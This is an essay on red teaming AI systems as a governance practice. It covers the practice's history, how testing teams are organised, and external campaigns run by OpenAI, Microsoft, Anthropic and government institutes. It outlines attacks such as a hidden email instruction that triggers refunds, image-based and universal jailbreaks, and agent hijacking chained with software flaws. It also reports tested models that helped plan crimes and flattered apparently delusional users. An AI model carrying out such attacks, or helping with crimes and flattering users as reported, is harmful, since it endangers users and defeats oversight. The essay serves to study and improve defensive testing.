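# Red teaming as a governance practice: who takes part, who acts on the findings, and what publishing them achieves

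## What is red teaming, and when does it become a way of governing?

Red teaming means appointing a group of people, the red team, to look for ways a system, plan or organisation could fail or be misused. The blue team builds or defends the thing being examined and must fix the problems the red team finds. Armies, intelligence agencies and software companies have used red teaming for decades. Developers of large AI models widely adopted it after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

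Definitions of red teaming differ mostly in breadth. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, used a broad one in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003). It included teams that play an adversary, devil's advocates who criticise a plan, and advisory groups that offer a judgement from outside the usual process. In each case an organisation deliberately commissions a challenge to itself. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) also defines a red team by its task of challenging an organisation's "plans, programmes, ideas and assumptions". The ministry uses a separate term, "red cell", for a team that adopts the viewpoint of an enemy, which is what most people outside defence picture when they hear "red team".

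A red team has no power of its own. It reports findings, each of which records a failure or risk, the evidence for it, and the conditions in which it appeared. What happens next depends on who receives the report and what that person is required to do with it. Red teaming becomes a way of governing when someone with authority over the decision must respond to the findings.

### From war games to language models

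The name "red teaming" comes from the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran military simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), who recount this history in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the colours further back to a Prussian table-top war game of 1812, but they rely on popular history websites for this earlier origin.

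Computer security borrowed the idea in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency began sending teams to attack classified systems as an intruder would. Outsiders were doing similar work uninvited. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues) describes how hackers, first treated as suspects, came to be accepted as professionals. In 1998 the US Senate invited members of L0pht, a hacker collective, to testify on computer security, and by the early 2010s Google and Facebook were paying outsiders who reported flaws. The US Army took the idea in a different direction after the attacks of September 2001 and the intelligence failures in Iraq, setting up a school at Fort Leavenworth that taught officers to question assumptions and argue the contrary case. By the time AI companies adopted the term, it covered two different activities, breaking into a system and challenging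 a plan.

US policy on AI leaned towards the first. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), it defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...". Dedicated teams usually do the testing using adversarial methods, often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developers. They look for flaws such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, and risks from misuse.

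The executive order's definition of red teaming is broader than the usual meaning in security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, in *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order*, pointed out that the definition does not necessarily require adversarial attacks. It is also narrower than the military meaning, because it only covers tests of AI systems. The order counts any software, hardware or tool that runs even partly on AI as an AI system, but not a company's plans or its reasons for building the system.

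President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). This ended the federal requirement that developers of the most powerful models share their red-team results with the government. In June 2026 Trump signed an order on testing new models that relies on companies' voluntary cooperation, as Alabama Public Radio reported in *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). European law, by contrast, requires developers to disclose adversarial testing.

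### Three things a red team can examine

Suppose an online shop gives a language model access to its customer email and lets it issue refunds. A red team could examine the model's outputs by typing in prompts to see whether the model will write abuse or explain how to commit fraud. The team could also examine the whole system in use, for example by checking whether a customer can hide an instruction in an email that makes the model issue a refund the shop does not owe. The system could fail in this way even if the model behaved well in every conversation with the testers, because the fault lies in the connection between the inbox and the payment tool. Or the team could examine the organisation's plans and assumptions by asking why the shop decided that refunds needed no human approval, who would notice a slow loss, and whether the launch date would move if a test went badly.

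Red teams can examine plans and assumptions without trying to break anything. In 1998 Donald Rumsfeld chaired a committee on the ballistic missile threat, and the Defense Science Board cites it as an example of a devil's-advocate team. The committee's members looked at the same data as the intelligence agencies, identified other paths that adversaries might take, and came to different conclusions.

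Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teaming has narrowed to testing the model's outputs. In their account, red teaming began as a critical exercise that took place before an organisation committed itself to a project, whereas AI companies now mostly test something they have already built. They propose micro-level red teaming, which covers the model, and macro-level red teaming, which follows the system through inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the team asks whether the problem needs AI, who stands to lose, and what the system must never be allowed to do. At retirement, it asks what happens to the stored data and to people whose work depends on the system.

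Their position paper gives no count of the exercises in each category, but other evidence points the same way. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported after a workshop with companies, academics and officials that most exercises test single models in isolation. Singh and colleagues, who interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events, found that prompting was the dominant method. All of this evidence describes practice in 2025 or earlier.

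Testers have decent reasons to test only the model. Their hours are limited, and a model is easy to reach and its replies are easy to save. But in CSET's own example, where the worry is that a language model will help criminals break into computer networks, how much it helps depends on the attacker's skill, how the attacker uses the model, and the network under attack. Tests of the model alone might capture something of the first two but will miss the network entirely.

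Widening the term also has drawbacks. One security practitioner told Singh and colleagues that his field regards tests for fairness or ethics as "not really red-teaming". The UK Ministry of Defence has widened the term furthest. Its handbook moves away from formal teams, which it describes as slow and expensive to set up, towards a "red team mindset" that anyone can apply to daily work. This may well improve decisions, but it is of little use for governing, because a mindset produces no report and obliges nobody to respond.

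### From appointment to publication

For red teaming to govern anything, eight steps have to happen in sequence. The Defense Science Board's advice is mainly about the early steps, and that of Majumdar and colleagues is mainly about the later ones.

| Step | What happens | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint | A person with authority names the team, its task and its reporting line | Criticism comes from volunteers, and managers can treat it as grumbling |
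| Give access | The team gets the systems, documents and staff it needs | A clean result may mean only that the team never reached the weak part |
| Search | The team tries to make the thing fail | The team exists on paper and gives false comfort |
| Record | The team writes down each failure, its evidence and its conditions | Nobody can reproduce the failure, or show later who knew of it |
| Decide | A named person orders a repair, delays the launch or accepts the risk | Findings sit in a queue while the launch goes ahead by default |
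| Repair | The blue team changes the system | The company knows about the flaw and keeps it |
| Retest | The red team repeats its original test | A patch against one version of an attack passes for a cure |
| Publish | The company tells outsiders what the team found and what it did about it | Outsiders have only the company's word, and other developers with the same flaw learn nothing |

The Defense Science Board judged the Pentagon's record with red teams "mixed at best", and most of the causes of failure it listed arise between one of these steps and the next. Some teams lose their independence or start guessing what the sponsor wants to hear. Others are so far from the decision that nobody needs to listen to them, or have so little contact with the blue team that they become just another critic on the sidelines. Organisational studies directly address how a company should balance independence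 against contact.

The board's best example of a working arrangement is a US Navy programme, founded in the early 1970s, to find weaknesses that the Soviet Union might exploit in American missile submarines. Its staff had access to the details of the submarine programme and were free to criticise it. They answered to a senior official outside that programme's management, who could order corrections. The board credited these principles, steady funding and competent people for the red team's survival over some thirty years. Few red teams last that long, but survival is weaker evidence that the arrangement worked than a record of weaknesses fixed would be.

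Leaders can be obliged to answer a red team's findings without being obliged to agree with them. The board wanted leaders to consider a red team's work seriously but added that this "does not imply acceptance". Majumdar and colleagues also hold that an organisation need not fix every risk its red team identifies. In the shop, the head of payments might decide to keep automatic refunds below £20 because the possible loss is small, and review that decision in three months. If she puts this in writing under her own name, it is a risk acceptance, meaning a recorded decision to proceed without removing a known risk. If she says nothing and the launch goes ahead, customers are affected the same way that day, but nobody has made a decision that anyone can later question. The decision is therefore the most important step for governance, since a company can carry out all the others and still have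 a red team that only informs.

CSET observes that red teaming "does not improve security, it only attempts to measure it". Fixing the flaws improves security, and retesting shows whether the fixes worked. Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to track findings, rank them by risk, fix them, and then check that the fixes have not created new problems. They call red teaming without these steps "performative". A good retest repeats the original attack and then tries variations of it. For example, the shop's engineers might respond to the hidden-instruction attack by filtering emails that contain the word "refund". The original attack would then fail, but an attacker who wrote "reimburse" would still get paid.

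Military warnings about leaks need not conflict with civilian calls for publication, because a leak breaches a team member's agreement, while publication can be part of that agreement from the start. The Defense Science Board lists leaks to outsiders among the causes of failure, because a team that leaks loses the confidence of the people who decide. Participants in CSET's workshop wanted more openness, so that outsiders could judge how well a company had tested. Majumdar and colleagues recommend coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer first and the public later, after an agreed time for repair. An army that publishes the weaknesses in its war plan helps the enemy, whereas a company's customers bear the risk of a product whose test results they cannot see. Without publication, a red team can still govern a company from within, but it gives outsiders no influence over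 the company. Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli (2024) warned in *Red Teaming AI* that loosely defined testing could then become a "rubber stamp" by which companies certify their own products.

### What a clean result is worth

Red teaming can prove that a weakness exists, but not that there are none. One email that triggers a wrongful refund proves that such emails exist, but even if a thousand emails trigger nothing, the next one might. CSET adds that when a company promises to red-team a model for safety, people often take this to mean that the model will be safe afterwards, though the company has only promised to look for failures.

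Ordinary random testing can close part of this gap. Suppose a system fails in some unknown share *p* of real uses, and testers draw *n* of those uses at random and see no failure. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. A system that failed once in every thousand uses would still get through 3,000 trials without a failure about one time in twenty, and it would fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. To lower the bound to one in a million, the testers would need about three million clean trials, all on the same version of the system.

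Red-team results do not support even this conclusion, because the calculation assumes that the trials are independent and drawn at random from real use. Red teamers deliberately choose inputs that they expect to cause trouble, and the reply to one attempt shapes the next, so 3,000 failed attacks may amount to 3,000 variations on six ideas. They do not yield a failure rate, and it is not clear whether they would lead a reader to overstate or understate it. Where the team searched hard, finding nothing may be stronger evidence than a random sample of the same size, but it is no evidence about problems that nobody thought to look for. Fazelpour and colleagues give the case of a system that looks free of discrimination because discrimination was not on the team's agenda. Similarly, if 40 attacks out of 1,000 succeed, it does not follow that 4% of customers will meet a failure.

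For deliberate misuse, the effort needed to get past a model's safeguards is probably a more useful measure than the average failure rate. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and may then be able to reuse whatever worked. Red teams can help measure that effort. CSET suggests testing the model both with and without its safeguards to see what they add. It also suggests measuring how much testers had to alter a prompt to get past the safeguards on successive versions. Both methods allow comparisons between versions, but they can't guarantee that any version is safe.

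CSET describes a red-team result as a snapshot of what can happen under specific conditions, so readers need to know those conditions as well as the result. Suppose the shop records that four specialists with access to the refund tool spent 200 hours on one version of the assistant and could not cause a wrongful payment. A manager can weigh that claim, and a second team can try to overturn it. Neither could do so if the shop recorded only that the assistant passed red teaming.

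## How should a company's own red team be set up?

A company setting up an internal red team must decide how closely the team should work with the people who build the product. At an online shop, for example, testers who sit beside the engineers know that the refund tool was rushed, and they can get a question answered in minutes. But they also hear the engineers explain repeatedly why a certain attack could never work, and eventually they stop trying it. Testers from a separate department haven't heard those explanations, but they may spend a month attacking a component that the engineers replaced last year, which gives the engineers a reason to ignore the rest of the report.

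Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, found both problems when they interviewed 17 people in China who test generative AI or work closely with those who do. A university researcher told them that testers who know how developers trained a model look for faults along the same route and become less creative. At some companies the two teams had merged. One tester said he spent his days planning attacks, running them and writing up suggested improvements. This is efficient, but someone who has proposed a fix has some reason to hope it works. An engineer on a psychological therapy product described the problem with distance. The psychologists his company brought in knew their questionnaires well but not how a generative model works, and users often found the questionnaires confusing when an AI sent them.

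The sample limits what can be concluded from these accounts. Ren and colleagues recruited through social networks and asked participants to suggest others, so some may share employers and opinions. More than half had been red teaming for less than a year, five were university researchers, and only two were women. Almost all of them spoke as red teamers, so the builders' side of each dispute is missing. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether companies with other arrangements found or fixed more problems. The interviews are good evidence that certain pressures exist and how they work, but not of how common they are, in China or anywhere else.

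### Israel's Devil's Advocate Unit

Before the war of October 1973, Israeli intelligence analysts agreed that Arab troop movements were no threat. After the war, Israel set up a small unit in military intelligence to argue against the prevailing view, as an official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, had recommended. The film *World War Z* later turned the idea into a rule that the tenth man must disagree when everyone else agrees. Majumdar and colleagues call that version somewhat fictionalised.

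The unit belongs to the Research Department, whose assessments it criticises, and works close to the department's analysts from day to day. It operates independently, however, and its head, a colonel, answers to the chief of the whole intelligence directorate rather than to the head of the Research Department.

The unit has often been wrong, which is to be expected because its task is to argue for the unlikely. In 2008 its head said that not many of its contrary assessments had held up. One exception came when Israel withdrew from southern Lebanon in 2000. Other analysts expected major fighting in the north, but the unit said that Hezbollah would keep things quiet, which it mostly did until 2006. The unit could warn senior military and political decision-makers, but it had no power to make them act. It wrote to them on 21 and 26 September 2023 to warn of a possible Hamas attack, and Hamas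 attacked on 7 October.

Requiring a critic to disagree can also give readers less reason to heed the critic's objections. Suppose one plan in ten has a serious flaw. If the critic must object to every plan, the chance of a flaw is still 10% after an objection, and readers can judge only by the arguments. Now suppose the critic objects only when persuaded that a plan is flawed, which happens with 60% of flawed plans and 20% of sound ones. Out of 100 plans, the critic objects to 6 of the 10 flawed ones and 18 of the 90 sound ones. An objection then raises the chance of a flaw to 6 in 24, or 25%.

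### Reporting line, money and numbers

A reporting line that bypasses the product's managers protects a red team from pressure to soften or drop a finding. One tester told Ren and colleagues that by the fifth day of an exercise his boss was hinting that the blue team had to win, to avoid trouble later. Another said his team broke into weather-prediction software through a back door and paused the sensors linked to the AI system. The defenders could not repair the fault because it lay in the architecture. Managers, who had earlier thought the team's fake disaster bulletins might make good social media promotion, were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

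Both men worked for outside firms that companies hire for testing, so having a paying client may have added to the pressure. Friction was milder inside a technology company, where an engineer who tested a virtual fitting-room app mentioned a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides.

A red team that reports directly to senior management can lose the engineers' trust. If every finding bypasses the engineers, they will probably stop telling the team what worries them. A sensible compromise is to send ordinary findings straight to the engineers and report to senior management only disputes and faults that the engineers decline to fix. Someone must also have the authority to stop a release, because the reporting line only determines who hears about a finding.

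If the product team controls the budget for testing, it can cut the testing when its own work runs late. The budget has to cover computing time as well as salaries. An engineer at an e-commerce company told Ren and colleagues that market leaders such as Microsoft were able to stress security, while companies trying to catch up cared about avoiding mistakes and keeping their user traffic. Ren and colleagues conclude that these companies use their scarce processors to make models more capable and do the minimum on safety. A protected budget prevents this, but the company then cannot move that money to the product in a bad month. The company may also keep paying for tests that nobody uses, so someone other than the product manager should review the budget from time to time.

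Very small red teams are easy to overrule. In one government project that Ren and colleagues heard about, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers. In another, the whole red team was four part-time interns. A tester from an outside firm said that blue teams usually have more people in the room, which the red team feels as social pressure. Rank may matter more than headcount here, since six senior testers would have been harder to ignore.

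The red team can be smaller than the defending team, because an attacker needs only one way in while defenders have to cover all of them. A large red team can also produce findings faster than anyone can deal with them. If the testers record ten findings a week and the engineers can repair six, 48 findings are still open after twelve weeks. When the backlog is growing like this, another engineer would do more for safety than another tester.

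Automation can partly make up for the shortage of people. One tester who needed large amounts of convincing misinformation to feed to a model found that ChatGPT could write many versions of a single false story. After his colleagues adopted the method, the red team began to lead the exercises instead of the blue team. Most of the other testers were less impressed. Eleven had high hopes for automated testing tools but did not rely on the ones they had, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs.

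### Targets, timing and turnover

A red team that cannot choose its own targets will find only the kinds of failure its managers already have in mind. Ren and colleagues describe several cases where testing had been reduced to a compliance list. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms, and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. At a social media company, four colleagues each watched for their own share of a keyword list and discussed nothing beyond it. A company might settle for this because, as the e-commerce engineer explained, regulators were unlikely to single out one offender among many. Her company therefore aimed to be the second least compliant. The keyword lists reflect Chinese rules on online content, but companies elsewhere could treat any fixed list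 of required tests the same way.

A red team that tests only the model can also miss ordinary software faults. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), written by members of Microsoft's AI Red Team, describes how the team found that an AI video-processing service relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common piece of video software. An attacker could upload a specially made video file and use it to reach Microsoft's internal resources. Prompting the model would not have revealed this. The engineers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access. This is the only one of the five detailed cases for which the paper also describes the repair.

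Testers who choose their own targets may disrupt a working service, or pursue exotic attacks because they are more interesting. To avoid the second problem, Bullwinkel and colleagues start from a harm that could happen in the real world and work backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. They found that simple methods often work as well as sophisticated ones. For example, one model usually refused a typed request for help with something illegal, but often complied when the testers wrote the same kind of request on an image. A manager in Ren and colleagues' study instead told testers to use their imaginations, assuming that engineers would already have fixed any attack documented online. A team can confirm that assumption only by testing the documented attacks too.

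The later red teaming starts, the harder its findings are to act on. Eleven participants told Ren and colleagues that red teaming began once the software existed, and four said it began just before release. At that stage, fixing a flaw in the basic design means redoing finished work, and coworkers may blame the red team for the delay. Majumdar and colleagues recommend holding a pre-mortem before development begins, in which people imagine that the project has failed and ask why. They also want the red team to check during design that engineers are including ways to monitor the system. In the shop, asking during design whether refunds need human approval takes one meeting, while asking once the tool is running may mean rebuilding it.

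Early testing also produces findings about designs that the engineers later abandon, and it gives the testers more time to absorb the builders' assumptions. The finished product still has to be tested. For its Phi-3 language models, Microsoft alternated rounds of testing and repair until the models withstood a wide range of attacks. For the last round, a company could add a few people who had no part in the earlier ones.

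Rotating the staff brings in people who don't yet share the team's assumptions about what is impossible, but the team loses knowledge when experienced testers leave. A tester who needs six months to learn a system spends a quarter of a two-year term learning it, and half of a one-year term. Staggering the moves helps by keeping some experienced people on the team at all times. Career incentives are a harder problem, since a tester who hopes to join the product team next year has a reason not to embarrass it. The case for rotation rests more on this kind of reasoning than on measurement. Newcomers alone are clearly not enough, because most of the testers Ren and colleagues met were new to the work and had little authority.

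### Appointed critics and sincere ones

A red team that challenges a plan has to get other people to think again. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth has tested whether critics can do this when they are only playing a part. She describes two of her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

In the first, which she began in 1998, participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing from eight bands that ran from $1 to over $525,000. Everyone favoured less than $150,000. The experimenters had scripted the arguments that each participant saw from the others. Some participants saw no disagreement, while others saw one person argue for a high award, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.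 The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate made identical arguments.

Afterwards the participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and weighed both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate came up with more reasons to support the position they already held, even though the technique is meant to challenge it.

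Perhaps the devil's advocate failed because nobody knew what she really believed. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested this with a management problem that groups of four discussed over eight rounds. An accomplice of the experimenters typed the same dissenting comments in every condition:

| What the participants knew about the dissenter | Result |
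|---|---|
| She disagreed sincerely, and nobody had asked her to | More solutions, and more creative ones |
| She was a devil's advocate whose own opinion was unknown | No such benefit |
| She was a devil's advocate who really agreed with the majority | No such benefit |
| She was a devil's advocate who believed what she argued | No such benefit |

The first and last rows matter most for red teams. In both, the dissenter held the same opinion, everyone knew it, and she typed the same words. The only difference was that in one the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate, which removed the benefit. Nemeth suggests that people treat a role-player differently, partly because nobody can persuade her to change her mind. If that is right, hiring real sceptics may not be enough, because colleagues may still discount an objection from someone whose job is to object.

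Nemeth mentions red teaming as a more elaborate form of devil's advocacy that is also likely to lack authenticity. This objection has little force for technical testing, because an email that tricks the shop's assistant into paying a refund works whatever the tester believes, and the engineers can send it themselves to check. The experiments are much more relevant to criticism of plans, where there is often nothing to demonstrate and the listener has to decide how seriously to take the critic. Even there, their evidence is limited, because the groups were small and had no stake in the outcome, and the researchers counted thoughts and solutions rather than checking whether anyone reached a better decision.

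The form of assigned criticism also affects the result. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Some groups used a devil's advocate, and others used dialectic inquiry, in which the critic must also offer a rival position. The devil's advocate groups produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans. Neither method involved sincere dissent, so the study does not show whether an assigned critic can match one who sincerely disagrees.

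A company should probably give its red team a question without dictating the answer. The shop could ask its red team whether refunds need human approval, instead of ordering it to argue that they do. A team that sometimes reports that a plan is sound has shown that it is not just playing a role. No experiment has tested whether this approach restores the benefit of sincere dissent, but it is easy to try.

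### How Microsoft and Anthropic organise the work

Microsoft's central AI Red Team, set up in 2018, had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products by October 2024. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45% of the products were apps and features, 24% were models, 16% were plugins and 15% were copilots, Microsoft's name for its AI assistants. About three quarters of the work therefore involved more than a model alone, whereas CSET found that model-only testing was typical.

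Bullwinkel and colleagues state that Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, while the product teams have the resources to deal with them. The red team therefore never has to judge its own fixes, but it depends on others to make them. It calls in specialists for subjects its members cannot judge themselves, such as medicine or chemical weapons. It also tested one family of models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, and found that Microsoft's English-only safety training carried over surprisingly well to the other languages.

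The workload of Microsoft's central red team has grown quickly. The news site DIGIT reported 67 operations for 2024, and Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) gives more than 100 for 2025. The same report gives a figure of nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. The periods differ and one operation can cover several products, but the red team evidently examines only a small share of what Microsoft releases. Microsoft says in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission that it uses the central team before deployment for its highest-risk systems and models. Whoever ranks the products by risk therefore strongly influences what the red team examines.

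Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, separated its testers from its engineers differently, by placing them in its policy division. *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models* (Goldman, 2025) described the company's Frontier Red Team as a group of about 15 researchers who studied how models could be misused in biology, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The team worked under Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, and had explicit instructions to publicise what it found. OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept their red teams closer to technical security and research. In March 2026 Anthropic moved the team into a new Anthropic Institute, also under Clark, alongside two groups that study the social and economic effects of AI (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks*, 2026). Anthropic tasked the institute with telling the world what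 the company learns about AI as it builds it.

A separate Safeguards team works closer to the product. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) says that this team both identifies potential misuse and builds defences against it. Anthropic thus keeps one team at a distance and combines red and blue team work in another, which seems a reasonable way to avoid relying on either arrangement alone.

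The Frontier Red Team sits outside the engineering hierarchy, which should protect it from engineering deadlines but exposes it to other incentives. Jen Weedon, who studies red teaming at Columbia University, told Goldman that a team's place in the organisation shapes its incentives, and that at Anthropic talk of safety "doubles as strategy" in Washington. Researchers who must publicise their results may favour dangers that officials find striking over dull faults that customers meet every day. The team's leader, Logan Graham, said that the people who join it are probably more convinced than most that AI models will keep getting better. Nemeth would approve of their sincerity, but the company shares this conviction, so the team may be poorly placed to question it. The leadership has not rotated either. In a biography filed with the US Congress, Graham (2025) lists himself as head of the team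 since November 2022.

### Working conditions

Red teamers spend much of their time provoking a model into producing disturbing material. Most of the companies that Ren and colleagues heard about offered no formal psychological support, and testers relied on each other or kept quiet. One tester said that his company gave some guidance in meetings but left staff responsible for their own mental health. Images and video were the most distressing, especially for people who had to label large numbers of them.

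Managers sometimes responded by giving the work to other people. The engineer at the e-commerce company said that the testers of AI-generated pornography were mostly men at first. Some of them left or moved to other work after saying that it affected them, and women, whom managers considered less likely to quit, gradually took over. This is one participant's account, but it fits the wider pattern in the interviews, where the unpleasant work fell to students, recent graduates and others with little power to refuse it. Staff in that position would also find it hard to insist that managers act on their findings.

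Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend that red teams have mental health support and procedures that let people step away from disturbing material when they need to. Both take up working hours, so a company has to allow for them when it decides how many testers to hire. Automated filters could spare testers some exposure, but one of the researchers Ren and colleagues interviewed pointed out that somebody first has to look at the material and label it to train the filter.

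## Which outsiders should take part, and what do they add?

People who work for the same company tend to share their training, their language and their idea of a typical customer. Outsiders can supply what the company lacks, but no single group of them supplies all of it. The online shop needs someone who attacks software for a living to test whether an email can trick its assistant into paying a refund, and someone who reads Tamil to test whether the assistant insults customers who write in that language. A company therefore has to decide what it wants to learn before it can decide whom to ask, and whoever makes that first decision strongly influences what the outsiders find.

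### How OpenAI runs an external campaign

OpenAI has brought in outside testers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, give four goals for the work:

- **Discovering new risks.** Testers who talked to GPT-4o found that it sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's own voice.
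- **Testing existing safeguards.** Testers got sexual images out of DALL-E by using "visual synonyms", which are descriptions of things that look like the forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before release.
- **Adding expertise.** Scientists assessed how well the o1 models could write protocols for biological experiments, and what they knew about laboratory safety.
- **Getting an independent assessment.** Outside opinions reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest.

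The fourth goal is the hardest to reach this way, because OpenAI chooses the testers, the version of the model and the first list of topics. Its staff first ask what could go wrong, who would be harmed and who or what would cause the harm. They then recruit people with relevant expertise, based on early test results, past problems and the system's expected uses. They gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the possibility of the model acting autonomously or seeking power for GPT-4, and to misleading images and bias for DALL-E 3. They may also vary the group by profession, education, gender, age, location and language. The testers can add topics once they begin, but if nobody at the company thought of a risk, OpenAI may not invite anyone who would have recognised it.

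OpenAI also decides which version of the system the testers see. Ahmad and colleagues describe four levels of access:

| What testers receive | What they can learn | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| An early model without safeguards | What the model can basically do, while the company can still change its later training | It is harder to use, may not show everything the finished model can do, and takes extra engineering to provide |
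| An unreleased model with some safeguards | Whether the model refuses harmful requests, and what later training has added to its abilities | It is not as safe as the planned product |
| An unreleased model with safeguards in the model and the surrounding system | Whether the filters around the model work | It may lack the monitoring and enforcement that the released product has |
| The released product | How everything works together, including tools and account enforcement | Customers are already using it |

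The choice involves the same trade-off as the timing of internal tests, because early findings can lead to more changes but may be obsolete by launch. A company that can afford only one round has to pick one level.

How testers access the model also affects what they can test. With a programming interface, they can send large numbers of automated prompts, while in the ordinary product they see what a customer would see. OpenAI has also used a platform that displays several answers side by side. The company gives testers open-ended instructions when it wants to discover unfamiliar risks, but to check a known risk it may tell them which kind of attacker to imitate and how to present the results.

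OpenAI asks each outside tester to record the prompt and the reply, or the whole conversation, along with the type of harm, a severity rating and the reasons for the rating. The reasons are important because testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable. The testers supply the evidence, but after the campaign OpenAI's staff decide whether each example breaks a company policy and, if no policy covers it, whether to write one. Ahmad and colleagues, in their paper for OpenAI, say that red teaming also needs thresholds set by people outside the company and ways to hold someone accountable for the risks it uncovers.

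### Specialists and government institutes

A subject expert can notice mistakes and dangers that others would miss. Ahmad and colleagues expect such experts to become harder to find, because testers will need more knowledge to judge the answers of more capable models. Their expertise is also narrow. A biologist can say whether a set of instructions would work in a laboratory but may not know how to get past the filter meant to block them.

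Specialist testing organisations can find ways past a system's filters and also criticise the design behind them. In 2025 one of them, FAR.AI, spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. According to VentureBeat, it found only three partial vulnerabilities. It still objected that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, so an attacker who got past the monitoring might get past all of them. This criticism is probably more useful to OpenAI than the three vulnerabilities, because it applies to attacks not yet tried. But 40 hours is a short time, and skill at attacking a system does not qualify anyone to say how much risk its users should bear.

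Government institutes can combine both kinds of skill and add knowledge of national security. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two such collaborations. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined ChatGPT Agent and found two software flaws that seemed useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them. CAISI then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on any website they had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

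A team that only wrote prompts would have missed the software flaws, and a conventional security team might have dismissed them. OpenAI says CAISI dismissed them at first, while CyberScoop reports that OpenAI's own engineers did. If CyberScoop is right, the outsiders overturned the company's judgement, which would be stronger evidence of their value, but OpenAI's account is closer to the events.

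The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) worked for longer and had deeper access. From May 2025 it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and the reasoning text of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off individual protections so that the testers could examine the others separately. The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some described universal jailbreaks (methods that defeat the safeguards across many forbidden requests), and others described settings that let harmful material in or out unchecked.

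Testers with this much access find flaws that a real attacker would struggle to find. This gives the company a chance to fix the flaws before an attacker finds them, but the testers' success does not show how easily a criminal could do the same. OpenAI reports that, in UK AISI's view, the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who tried it.

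Most of what the public knows about this work comes from the companies the institutes tested. When NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, announced the results, it referred readers to blog posts by OpenAI and Anthropic, and UK AISI did the same. UK AISI says it tests safeguards to inform governments and to help developers improve security, and neither purpose requires it to tell the public everything it learns. Both collaborations concentrated on attackers and weapons, and neither was designed to find an assistant that gives bad advice about food allergies or treats some customers worse than others.

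### Rival developers

Companies that build competing models are among the organisations that know most about testing a large model. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own internal tests on each other's public models, and they published the results on 27 August. Each company relaxed some of the external filters that would have blocked the other's tests.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half of the exercise. The researchers used a version of Claude to hold thousands of simulated conversations with the models under test, and another to score them. In these simulations, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped users plan serious crimes when the background instructions encouraged it, and a direct request was usually enough. OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well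 as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In the worst cases, models from both companies eventually encouraged users who seemed delusional.

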